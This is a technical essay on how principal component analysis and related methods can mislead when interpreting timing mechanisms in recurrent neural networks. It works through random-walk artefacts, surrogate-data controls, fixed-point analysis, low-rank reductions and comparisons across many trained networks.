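A random walk moves by an independent random step each time and has no plan at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA makes of one when the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps $n$. The share of variance along the $k$-th component, and the walk's position on it at step $t$, are

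$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}, \qquad X_k(t) = \frac{A}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

where $A$ is about $\sqrt{2n}/\pi$ for steps of length 1. The first component therefore holds $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, and the first two hold 76%. (The paper divides by the walk's total before centring, which on its own would give $2/(\pi^2k^2)$. Its further requirement that the shares add up to 1 restores the correct result.) Each component is a clean cosine, with no visible trace of the randomness.

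Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the path in the plane of the first two components is a parabola:

$$X_2 = \frac{X_1^2}{A} - \frac{A}{2}$$

Its tightest bend is at the halfway point, where the radius of curvature is $A/2$, a quarter of the arc's width. For 1,000 steps of length 1, the plot and the walk compare as follows:

| | All dimensions | First two components |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | 1,000 | 42 |
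| Distance from start to end | 32 | 28 |
| Turning angle between steps | 90° | 0.13° on average, 127° in total |
| Speed | Constant | Zero at both ends, peaks at 29% and 71% of the way |

Someone who saw only the plot could report a smooth trajectory that starts from rest, speeds up, and slows before the response, although none of that happened.

Drift is more misleading when durations are compared. If the walk lasts twice as long, $A$ and the arc's radius and length all grow by a factor of 1.41, while its mean speed falls to 0.71 of its earlier value. On a log scale, these values are midway between those for constant distance and constant speed. Drift alone could therefore produce an intermediate result in a PCA plot of noisy data. It does not explain Goudar and Buonomano's speed result, which they calculated from the recurrent component of noise-free runs.

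The effect doesn't require the limit of very many dimensions. *the purposeful drunkard*, a January 2025 blog post on interpreting neural networks, plots random walks in spaces of increasing size. In 5 dimensions the plot still looks random, but with 250 points in 25 dimensions it looks orderly, and in 500 dimensions the walk appears to cross the plot in a purposeful direction. The writer had earlier mistaken a similar picture for a hidden bias in a sampling algorithm.

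A leak weakens the effect. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyzed a random walk that is pulled towards the origin in proportion to its distance from it, which is how noise behaves in unconnected leaky units. With a time constant of 25 milliseconds and a one-second trial, the leading component explains only about 5% of the variance, and no clear arc appears. The artefact therefore requires drift that is slow compared with the trial, which recurrent connections can produce even when individual units have short time constants.

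 The artefact therefore needs drift that is slow compared with the trial, which recurrent connections can supply even when single units forget quickly.

Averaging over trials does not remove random drift. The average of 100 independent random walks is another random walk a tenth of the size, and PCA finds the same components whatever the overall scale. Finding the components in one half of the trials and projecting the other half onto them nearly removes drift that differs between trials, but preserves a repeatable trajectory.

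### Oscillations without an oscillator

Smooth signals produce the same kind of picture without any random walk. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that PCA yields oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth or shifted in time. Waves describe smooth data efficiently, so PCA finds them whether or not anything oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

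An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts do this. Let every neuron carry the same bump $z(t)$ with its own weight $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t) = a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t)$$

Without shifts, the state moves out and back along a line. Shifts add a second direction, along which activity follows the bump's slope, first positive and then negative, so the path becomes a loop. For a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds and random shifts of about 100 milliseconds, the second direction carries about an eighth as much variance as the first.

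When researchers pool neurons from separate sessions, small differences in the animal's timing can make the neurons' activity appear shifted in time relative to one another, and the resulting loop in the projected trajectory is then an artefact. In a simulated network all units run together, so the shifts are real. A neural sequence consists almost entirely of such shifts and works well as a clock, but its wavy components do not show that the network contains an oscillator.

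One reader of *the purposeful drunkard* defends these arcs on similar grounds. The reader conjectures, with a partial proof, that when a process develops in stages, the first component tends to track its progress and the second turns at the midpoint of that progress, which may differ from the midpoint in time. For a timing network, an off-centre turning point would suggest that the activity changes faster in one half of the trial. But a random walk with larger early steps would also produce an off-centre turning point, so finding one does not show that the network has a clock.

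Dyer and Kording doubt that switching methods solves the problem, because each method is designed to find a particular kind of structure. They cite evidence that jPCA, a variant of PCA built to detect rotations, can find them where none exist.

### Averaging, stretching and filtering

Averaging across trials can create a ramp that no single trial contains. If a unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a uniformly random moment between 1 and 2 seconds, its average climbs steadily throughout that second. Jitter can also make a burst look as if it scales with the interval. Suppose a unit's burst has the same 100-millisecond standard deviation on every trial, but its timing varies across trials with a standard deviation of 10% of the elapsed time. The averaged burst then has a standard deviation of about 180 milliseconds when it is centred on 1.5 seconds and 316 milliseconds when it is centred on 3 seconds.

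Averaging trials of unequal length adds a reversal to the trajectory that no single trial contains. Suppose a unit ramps from 0 to 1 over each trial, and half the trials last two seconds and half last three. The average reaches 0.83 just before 2 seconds, then drops to 0.67 because only the long trials remain.

Stretching trials to a common length before PCA avoids the reversal but can create the scaling being tested for. For example, a unit that ramps at the same slope in every trial tracks absolute time, but its three-second and six-second ramps coincide once the trials are stretched and, as is common, normalized to the same mean and variance. Running a separate PCA for each duration is riskier still. Even two unrelated random walks both follow $\cos(\pi t/T)$ on their first component, where $T$ is the duration, so they match after stretching.

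In *Distributed coding of duration in rodent prefrontal cortex during time reproduction*, Henke, Bunk and colleagues (2021) recorded 1,766 neurons while gerbils watched a black screen for 3 to 7.5 seconds and then walked for the same length of time. For each neuron, they found the centre of mass of its activity in time and divided it by the value for the 5.25-second stimulus. Perfect scaling would give ratios from 0.57 to 1.43, and the measured ratios came close to this both while the animals measured the interval and while they reproduced it.

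During measurement, a gerbil cannot know how long the screen will stay black, so its neurons cannot scale their activity to the final duration. The index indicates scaling anyway, because a neuron that fires at a constant rate has its centre of mass halfway through the interval, however long the interval is. Henke and colleagues exposed this problem by shuffling the neurons' identities between durations. In repeated samples of a tenth of the data, the real indices differed significantly from the shuffled ones almost every time for reproduction, but only about 30% of the time for measurement.

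Filtering affects fast trials more than slow ones. A Gaussian filter of width $\sigma$ shrinks a circular path with angular frequency $\omega$ by a factor of $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$. With a 100-millisecond filter, a circle completed in one second shrinks to 82% of its radius, and the same circle completed in two seconds shrinks to 95%. The slow path then looks 16% wider than the fast one, and its speed appears to be 0.58 times the fast path's speed instead of the true 0.5. Keeping too few components mostly affects how much the paths appear to overlap, because it can hide small offsets like those between the pedalling loops.

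### Surrogate data and control networks

A useful control reproduces the properties of the data that don't reflect a timing signal, such as smoothness, and nothing else. One reader of *the purposeful drunkard* suggests shuffling the data to break their correlations, then comparing the variances along the principal components with those of the original data. This control is too weak for a trajectory because shuffling the time points destroys the smoothness. A random walk, which has 61% of its variance on one component, would therefore appear highly significant.

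Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) devised a stricter method, which *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* describes as a test of whether a feature goes beyond what simpler features of the data already predict. It treats the data as a block of numbers $Z_{tkc}$ for times, units and conditions. After subtracting the averages, it measures how activity covaries between times, between units and between conditions. For times, as *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* writes it,

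$$\Sigma^T_{ij} = \sum_{k}\sum_{c} \bar{Z}_{ikc}\,\bar{Z}_{jkc}$$

The method then draws artificial data sets that match these covariances on average and are otherwise as random as possible. If only the time covariance has to match, this means drawing each unit's time course independently from a normal distribution with that covariance. The artificial data sets are as smooth as the real data, so PCA produces the same kinds of arcs and waves from them.

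For a timing network, the whole check could run as follows:

1. Keep single trials at their original speed, and split them into two halves. Find components and train decoders on one half, and test them on the other.
2. Calculate the speed ratio, curvature or overlap from all the units.
3. Draw 1,000 surrogates with matching covariances for times, units and conditions. Process them exactly like the data, and count how many give as strong a result.
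4. Repeat the measurement in untrained networks with the same inputs, noise and number of units.
5. Repeat it in networks trained on the same stimuli and responses, but with variable delays and no reason to time them.

The surrogate method needs the same number of time points in every condition. Cutting all trials to the shortest duration is safer than stretching them, although it discards the end of the longer trials. A null result may only reflect a small number of units. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotations in neural activity were stronger than in the surrogates, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the few muscle signals in the comparison.

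The untrained networks have to be tested at the same noise level as the trained network, because an experimenter could otherwise make decoding succeed or fail by choosing the noise level. Without noise and from a fixed initial state, every trial of an untrained network is identical, and a decoder can recover the time perfectly as long as no state recurs. With noise, a chaotic network's trials soon diverge and decoding fails.

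## Testing the reading with interventions, weights and other networks

In a simulated network, a researcher can test an account of timing directly by changing whatever is supposed to set the pace and checking whether the interval changes as predicted. The researcher can also calculate the speed from the weights, or train more networks to see whether they use the same mechanism, since networks trained in exactly the same way may keep time differently. These tests can separate accounts that the geometry of the trajectories cannot, because trajectories that look alike may respond very differently to a new input.

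### Pushing the state off its path

Goudar and Buonomano argue that their trained network follows attracting trajectories, so that a state pushed off its path returns to it. To test this, they sent random noise to the units for 25 milliseconds, or one time constant. The pulse came either halfway through the spoken digit, while sound was driving the network, or a tenth of the way through the handwriting, when the network had no input. They switched off all other noise and ran ten trials for each of 70 new recordings.

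After a strong pulse during the handwriting of a "three", the pen briefly left its course and then returned. Across all the recordings, the image classifier's scores fell gradually as the pulses grew stronger. Pulses during the sound did less harm than pulses during the handwriting.

If the trajectories were not attracting, a strong pulse should have ruined the rest of the digit, because a chaotic network amplifies small differences. The result is good evidence that the state returns to its path, but weaker evidence about timing, because the state can return at the wrong point.

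Suppose the state moves 2 units every 100 milliseconds, and a pulse pushes it 1 unit forward along its path, to where it would have been 50 milliseconds later. Without input, the velocity depends only on the state, so nothing corrects the error and the network finishes 50 milliseconds early. A sideways push can also leave a lasting timing error if the state rejoins the path too far ahead or behind. The classifier scored only the image of the finished digit, so writing a digit too early would not have lowered its score. A test of the timing would measure how much each pulse shifts the later pen movements in time.

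The sound changes from moment to moment, so it gives the network a way to correct timing errors that an undriven network lacks. This may be one reason why pulses did less harm during the sound. Goudar and Buonomano offer another reason, that external input suppresses chaotic activity.

### Changing the speed input during a trial

Hardy and colleagues tested the pace more directly in a speed-switch experiment. They lowered the tonic input mid-trial, and the state moved from the fast trajectory to the slow one.

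The times of the network's five taps can be used to work out what other accounts would predict. In a fast trial the taps come at about 163, 513, 750, 1,200 and 1,750 milliseconds, and in a slow trial each comes four times as late. Suppose the input drops from the fast to the slow level at 1,000 milliseconds, after the third tap, and the pace changes immediately.

| Account | Next two taps |
|---|---|
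| The current input sets the pace, and the network keeps its place in the pattern | Fourth tap at 1,800 ms, fifth at 4,000 ms |
| The initial condition sets the pace for the whole trial | Fourth tap at 1,200 ms, fifth at 1,750 ms |
| The network switches to the slow trial's state at the same elapsed time | Second tap again at 2,050 ms, third again at 3,000 ms |

Hardy and colleagues saw movement in state space that fits the first row. By their account, the drop upset the balance between the input and the network's internal drives, so the state moved along the input axis. This widened the angle between the recurrent and decay drives, which slowed the state until the balance returned.

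This account also implies a short delay between a change of input and the resulting change in speed along the path. Because the input axis is almost at right angles to the path, the speed should change only as the state settles at its new level, over at least a few 50-millisecond time constants. If the input pushed the state along its path directly, the speed would change at once.

However, the input and the state's level along the input axis change together in this experiment. A researcher could separate them by pushing the state along the input axis while holding the input constant. If the level controls the pace, the state should speed up or slow down briefly and then recover.

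### Comparing predicted and measured speed

The network equation allows a similar test without a new simulation. One can shift a state from the slow trial along the input axis to the level it has in fast trials and calculate its velocity under the fast input. If only the level along that axis matters, this velocity should match the fast trial's at the corresponding point. Any shortfall must come from differences between the paths in other directions.

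Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a more general method, which looks for fixed points, where the state would not move, and slow points, where it would hardly move. Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be the velocity at state $\mathbf{x}$. The method starts from states the network visits and searches for nearby minima of

$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(\mathbf{x})\|^2$$

At a fixed point, $q$ is zero. Near it, a linear equation approximates the movement, and the equation's eigenvalues give the rates of growth, decay and rotation.

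Sussillo and Barak applied this to a network of 200 units that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. A constant input specified the frequency, much as a tonic input specifies an interval. They searched separately at each input level, with the input switched on, because the fixed points depend on the input. In every case they found a fixed point with two unstable dimensions in the middle of the loop that the network followed. The rotation rate at that point closely matched the target frequency for all 51 inputs, so they had predicted the network's pace from its weights and a state it never visited.

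Such predictions can fail when the loop is large. Consider two units that excite themselves with strength $a$ and push each other around a loop:

$$\tau\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + a\tanh x_1 - \tanh x_2, \qquad \tau\dot{x}_2 = -x_2 + \tanh x_1 + a\tanh x_2$$

At the fixed point in the centre, the eigenvalues are $(a - 1 \pm i)/\tau$. The predicted period is therefore $2\pi\tau$, or $6.3\tau$, whatever the value of $a$. The actual periods differ:

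| Self-excitation $a$ | Predicted period | Actual period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $6.3\tau$ | about $6.9\tau$ |
| 2 | $6.3\tau$ | about $16\tau$ |

Stronger self-excitation produces a larger loop, where the units saturate and drive each other around more slowly. Sussillo and Barak checked their approximation by confirming that the linear term was at least twice the quadratic term. That check would not detect the error here, because tanh has no quadratic term at zero, but comparing the predicted period with the measured one does.

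Some networks may keep time by passing slowly through a region that has no fixed point. Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable example:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2 - \left(x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} + a\right), \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

When $a$ is negative there are two fixed points. They merge when $a$ reaches zero and disappear when it is positive, but the state still slows down where they used to be, a region called a ghost. For small $a$, the state takes about $2\pi/\sqrt{a}$ to pass the ghost, which is 63 time units when $a$ is 0.01 and 126 when $a$ is 0.0025. So if a tonic input sets $a$, doubling the interval requires cutting $a$ to a quarter. A researcher who suspects this mechanism can check for that relationship and for a trajectory that spends most of the interval in one small region.

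Only some slow points work this way. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) uses the term "ghost" only for slow points that attract the state from every direction except the one in which it is drifting. Nearby trajectories then converge into a single channel, so one variable can describe their progress.

Fixed points may also have little to do with the timing. Hardy and colleagues trained their networks to return to rest after each pattern. They report that the real eigenvalues of the trained weights are below 1, which fits a stable resting state and helps explain why activity fades after an unfamiliar cue. But the timed trajectory is far from rest, so the eigenvalues at rest do not predict its speed.

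Untrained control networks present the opposite problem, because a search for fixed points could return many that play no role in the activity. *How high dimensional neural dynamics are confined in phase space* (2024) shows that the number of fixed points increases sharply when random networks become chaotic, which happens when the gain of their connections exceeds 1. The digit and tapping networks both started above that threshold, with a gain of 1.6.

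Researchers disagree about how far linear approximations can be trusted. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes that a theorem supports them near fixed points where every disturbance either grows or decays at first order. Other fixed points could cause problems in theory but have caused few in practice. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) objects that researchers choose the threshold for a slow point subjectively, that linear approximations are not valid around slow points, and that no single linear approximation can cover a region with several fixed points or a repeating loop. It instead fits nonlinear equations on spectral submanifolds, which are low-dimensional surfaces in state space.

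The objection about slow points is right about the theorem. Sussillo and Barak justify the linear approximation by a numerical condition, that the linear term outweighs both the remaining velocity and the quadratic term. They also tested the approximation by running it in place of a network that averaged its last two input pulses. At each step they used the linear equation for the nearest of 2,000 slow points, and the approximation followed the network's responses fairly closely. For a timing network, the equivalent test is whether the approximation responds at the right time.

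### A low-rank network that can be solved by hand

In low-rank networks, a researcher can calculate how a tonic input should affect the interval before running the network. Take a network of $N$ units with connections $W_{ij} = m_i n_j/N$, so that the recurrent signals can push the state in only one direction, $\mathbf{m}$. Once a tonic input of strength $u$ has settled, each unit's activity is $x_i = \kappa m_i + u I_i$, where $I_i$ is its input weight. The single variable $\kappa$ obeys

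$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j\tanh(\kappa m_j + u I_j)$$

Let the weights come from a joint normal distribution in which $n_j m_j$ averages 2 and the input weights have variance 1 and no relation to either pattern. In a large network the equation then becomes

$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} \approx (2g - 1)\,\kappa$$

where $g$ is the average slope of tanh across the units. While $\kappa$ is small, $g$ depends only on the input. Suppose each trial starts at $\kappa = 0.01$ and the network responds when $\kappa$ reaches 0.1:

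| Input strength $u$ | Average slope $g$ | Growth rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1/\tau$ | $2.3\tau$ |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | $0.65/\tau$ | $3.5\tau$ |
| 1 | 0.61 | $0.21/\tau$ | $10.9\tau$ |

The input slows the network by moving units away from zero, in either direction, to where tanh is flatter. It is orthogonal to both patterns, so it does not push $\kappa$ directly or supply the signal that the connections amplify. In a plot, the input would appear only as a constant offset.

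The equation also predicts what happens at new input levels. A straight line through the first two intervals would give about $4.8\tau$ at an input of 1, less than half the true value. At an input of about 1.34, the average slope falls to 0.5 and $\kappa$ stops growing, so the network never responds. Agreement well outside the range of training inputs is therefore a much stronger test of such a model than agreement at the input levels used in training.

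A network trained without constraints on its weights has no exact reduction of this kind. A researcher can still fit a low-rank network to its trajectories and then give both networks inputs that were not used in the fit. If the two networks produce different intervals, the fitted network has reproduced the trajectories but not the mechanism that sets their speed.

### Two tasks with the same output

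Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that different mechanisms can produce similar-looking activity. They trained 20 networks on each of two tasks, with 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory units per network. Both tasks required the same output, a ramp that started halfway through an interval of three or six seconds. In the context task, a brief pulse started the trial and a tonic input of 0.75 or 0.25 specified the short or long interval. In the stimulus task, a half-second pulse through one of two input channels both started the trial and specified the interval.

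When the researchers sorted the units by when each was most active in a trial, both tasks produced similar neural sequences. They then used the order from one interval to plot activity in the other. Units in the context networks were active in much the same order for both intervals, but the order changed in the stimulus networks.

To measure this, Zhou and colleagues found the moment in the long trial that was most similar to each moment in the short one. They compared these matched times with a family of ideal patterns, each absolute up to a breakpoint $b$ and stretched after it:

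$$t_{\text{long}} = \begin{cases} t & t \le b \\ b + \dfrac{6-b}{3-b}\,(t-b) & t > b\end{cases}$$

With $b = 0$ the pattern is pure scaling, and as $b$ approaches 3 it becomes pure absolute timing. With $b = 1$, the state two seconds into the short trial should match the state 3.5 seconds into the long one. The stimulus-specific index is 1 minus the correlation between the measured times and the closest ideal pattern, and it was higher in the stimulus networks.

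A low index shows that the two trials pass through corresponding stages in order, but not that they share a path. Because the index uses only the matched times, two trajectories could run far apart and still score zero. The index can also be low when the pacing is uneven, since the correlation between the two lists of matched times stays high whenever both rise steadily. For example, evenly spaced times and their squares have a correlation of about 0.97.

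Zhou and colleagues applied a similar index to single units. They classified units that scored above 0.5 as stimulus-specific and divided the rest into scaling and absolute units. In each task, more than half the units were of one type, either scaling or stimulus-specific.

The two types of network also responded differently to new inputs. When the researchers lowered the tonic input from 0.75 to 0.25 in small steps, the context networks produced intermediate intervals. When they mixed the two pulses in different proportions, the stimulus networks produced intervals close to either three or six seconds. Near an even mixture, the same input could produce the short interval on one trial and the long one on the next.

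The controls suggest that the continuous input is the cause. Removing the starting pulse from the context task made little difference. The context networks also generalised better when the tonic levels were as close as 0.55 and 0.45, and when the two stimulus pulses used overlapping input weights. But when the context cue was brief, the networks behaved more like the stimulus networks. This last comparison is the most informative because it changes how long the input lasts but keeps it on the same channel.

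The context networks generalised smoothly, but when Zhou and colleagues varied the noise, the stimulus networks made smaller errors and their response times varied less. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that a context network has usable trajectories between the trained ones, so noise can push the state onto a trajectory with a different pace. In a stimulus network, states between the two trained trajectories tend to move towards one or the other.

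The context networks also had more connections than the stimulus networks, but their connections were weaker on average. In both types of network, removing all the connections between excitatory units did little harm, while removing those from inhibitory to excitatory units raised the error most. However, these inhibitory-to-excitatory connections were also the most common and the strongest, so removing them was a larger disturbance to begin with.

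Zhou and colleagues also deleted units by type. Deleting inhibitory scaling units did the most damage in the context networks, whereas no single type stood out in the stimulus networks. This suggests that inhibitory scaling units matter in the context task, but not that they act as its clock, because deleting an inhibitory unit also removes inhibition that may keep the rest of the network stable. A useful control would delete other inhibitory units with the same number and total strength of connections.

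The two tasks lead to a prediction for animals. If a tone's loudness indicates the interval throughout the trial, a new loudness should produce an intermediate response time. If two brief odors indicate the two intervals, a mixture should produce one of the two trained intervals.

### Changing the training rule

A mechanism found in one network may result from how researchers trained that network. The reviewers of Goudar and Buonomano's digit paper asked whether the network's speed mechanism was "typical, or necessary", and whether it would still appear with a different training method.

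In response, Goudar and Buonomano trained a network by backpropagation through time, using only errors in the pen's movements. Training also adjusted the input weights, which it had not done before. The new network handled unfamiliar speaking rates less well than the original, but its trajectories for different speeds still ran side by side, and slower speech still produced slower and longer paths.

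This shows that innate training is not needed to produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that trained networks typically use the pattern, partly because Goudar and Buonomano report good results only when the initial weights are strong and form a random orthogonal matrix. Untrained networks and unconnected leaky units also show the pattern, so networks trained by two different methods could share it without having learned the same mechanism.

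They did not claim that the mechanism was necessary. In their reply, they said the model does not predict that learning would fail without a larger radius of curvature. To test necessity, a researcher would have to prevent differences in radius, for example by penalising them during training, and see whether the network could still learn. The reviewers found the additional network useful but did not think it fully answered their questions, and they asked for a clearer account of the model's limitations.

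Hardy and colleagues got a less consistent result for temporal scaling. Their networks trained by backpropagation generalised when the output was a ramp but not when it was the five-tap pattern. The ramp networks' trajectories ran in parallel, as trajectories did after innate training.

The failure cannot be attributed to backpropagation alone. The five networks trained on the taps had 300 units, compared with 1,800 in the main experiment, and every unit was connected to every other. They were also trained with five times the noise amplitude that Hardy and colleagues used for most of their innate training. Only innate training specified targets for individual units. Isolating the effect of the training rule would require networks with the same size, connections, noise and targets.

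At the speeds used in training, responses at a given elapsed time were more precise when the pattern was faster. This held both in networks trained by backpropagation and in echo-state networks, where training changed only the output weights. The precision effect is therefore a more general property of these networks than the ability to scale to new speeds, so seeing it in an animal would not show which training method best resembles the animal's learning.

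### Training many networks on the same task

Networks can also differ when the training method stays the same. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) first trained 10,000 two-unit networks. Each had to move its state from one point to another in ten time units. Some networks settled near the target, some circled past it repeatedly, and others passed it once and decayed to rest. Networks with these different mechanisms can reach the same state at the deadline and differ only afterwards.

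They then trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on three tasks, including a version of the Ready-Set-Go task with intervals of 20 to 50 time steps. All the networks had the same training method but started with random weights.

Two of these networks reproduced the trained intervals correctly but in different ways. In one, the state followed a nearly circular path after Ready, and Set sent it to a separate region for the second interval. In the other, the state followed the same path for both intervals, and Set moved it back to an earlier point.

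Delaying the Set pulse beyond the trained intervals exposed a difference between the two networks that had not been visible within those intervals. The first network's state kept circling until Set arrived. The second network responded before Set arrived, because its trajectory led straight to the Go response.

To compare all 400 networks, Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a small graph. Each node was a group of states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures, and the arrows showed how the network moved between groups with and without input. Four types of graph accounted for 93% of the networks. A classifier that used only activity from trained intervals predicted the type better than chance, but it confused two types that differed only after the Go response. Activity from normal trials may therefore not be enough to identify the mechanism.

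The design of the units also affected the solution. Turner and colleagues trained gated networks on the same task. The units in these networks can adjust how quickly they forget. The most common solution in one gated design did not appear in any of the 400 standard networks.

These results seem to contradict an earlier study of thousands of networks, which found much the same underlying dynamics across designs. Turner and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. The earlier tasks required an informative output throughout the trial, whereas theirs required one only at the end, which constrains the network less before then. This conjecture would also fit the results of Hardy and colleagues, whose backpropagation networks generalised when the output was a continuous ramp but not when it was a series of brief taps.

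The variety of solutions affects how many networks a study needs. If 10% of trained networks use a particular mechanism, a study with five networks has a 59% chance of missing it, and one with 20 has a 12% chance. A study needs 29 networks to bring that chance below 5%. Averaging across networks does not help, because the average of several mechanisms may not resemble any of them. It is better to classify each network first and then report how common each type is.

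### Recording only some of the units

Most of these tests require access to the whole network. An experimenter recording from an animal sees only a small sample of neurons, and the state of that sample, together with the input, does not determine the sample's velocity.

Suppose a researcher can observe unit $x$ but not unit $h$, which drives it:

$$\tau\dot{x} = -x + \tanh h, \qquad \tau\dot{h} = -h + 1.5\tanh h$$

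A brief cue at the start of the trial can leave $h$ near 1.29 or −1.29, where its own signals sustain it. Two trials can therefore differ only in the network's initial condition, yet when $x$ is zero, $x$ has a velocity of $0.86/\tau$ on one and $-0.86/\tau$ on the other. A researcher who recorded only $x$ would see one state with two velocities and might wrongly conclude that a tonic input from outside the network was controlling the speed.

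A researcher can test how much it matters to record only some units by hiding all but a random sample of a simulated network's units, repeating the analysis, and checking whether it still gives the answer known from the full network. A mechanism that depends on a few units is especially easy to miss. If ten of the 1,800 units in a network control its speed, a random sample of 100 has a 56% chance of including none of them.
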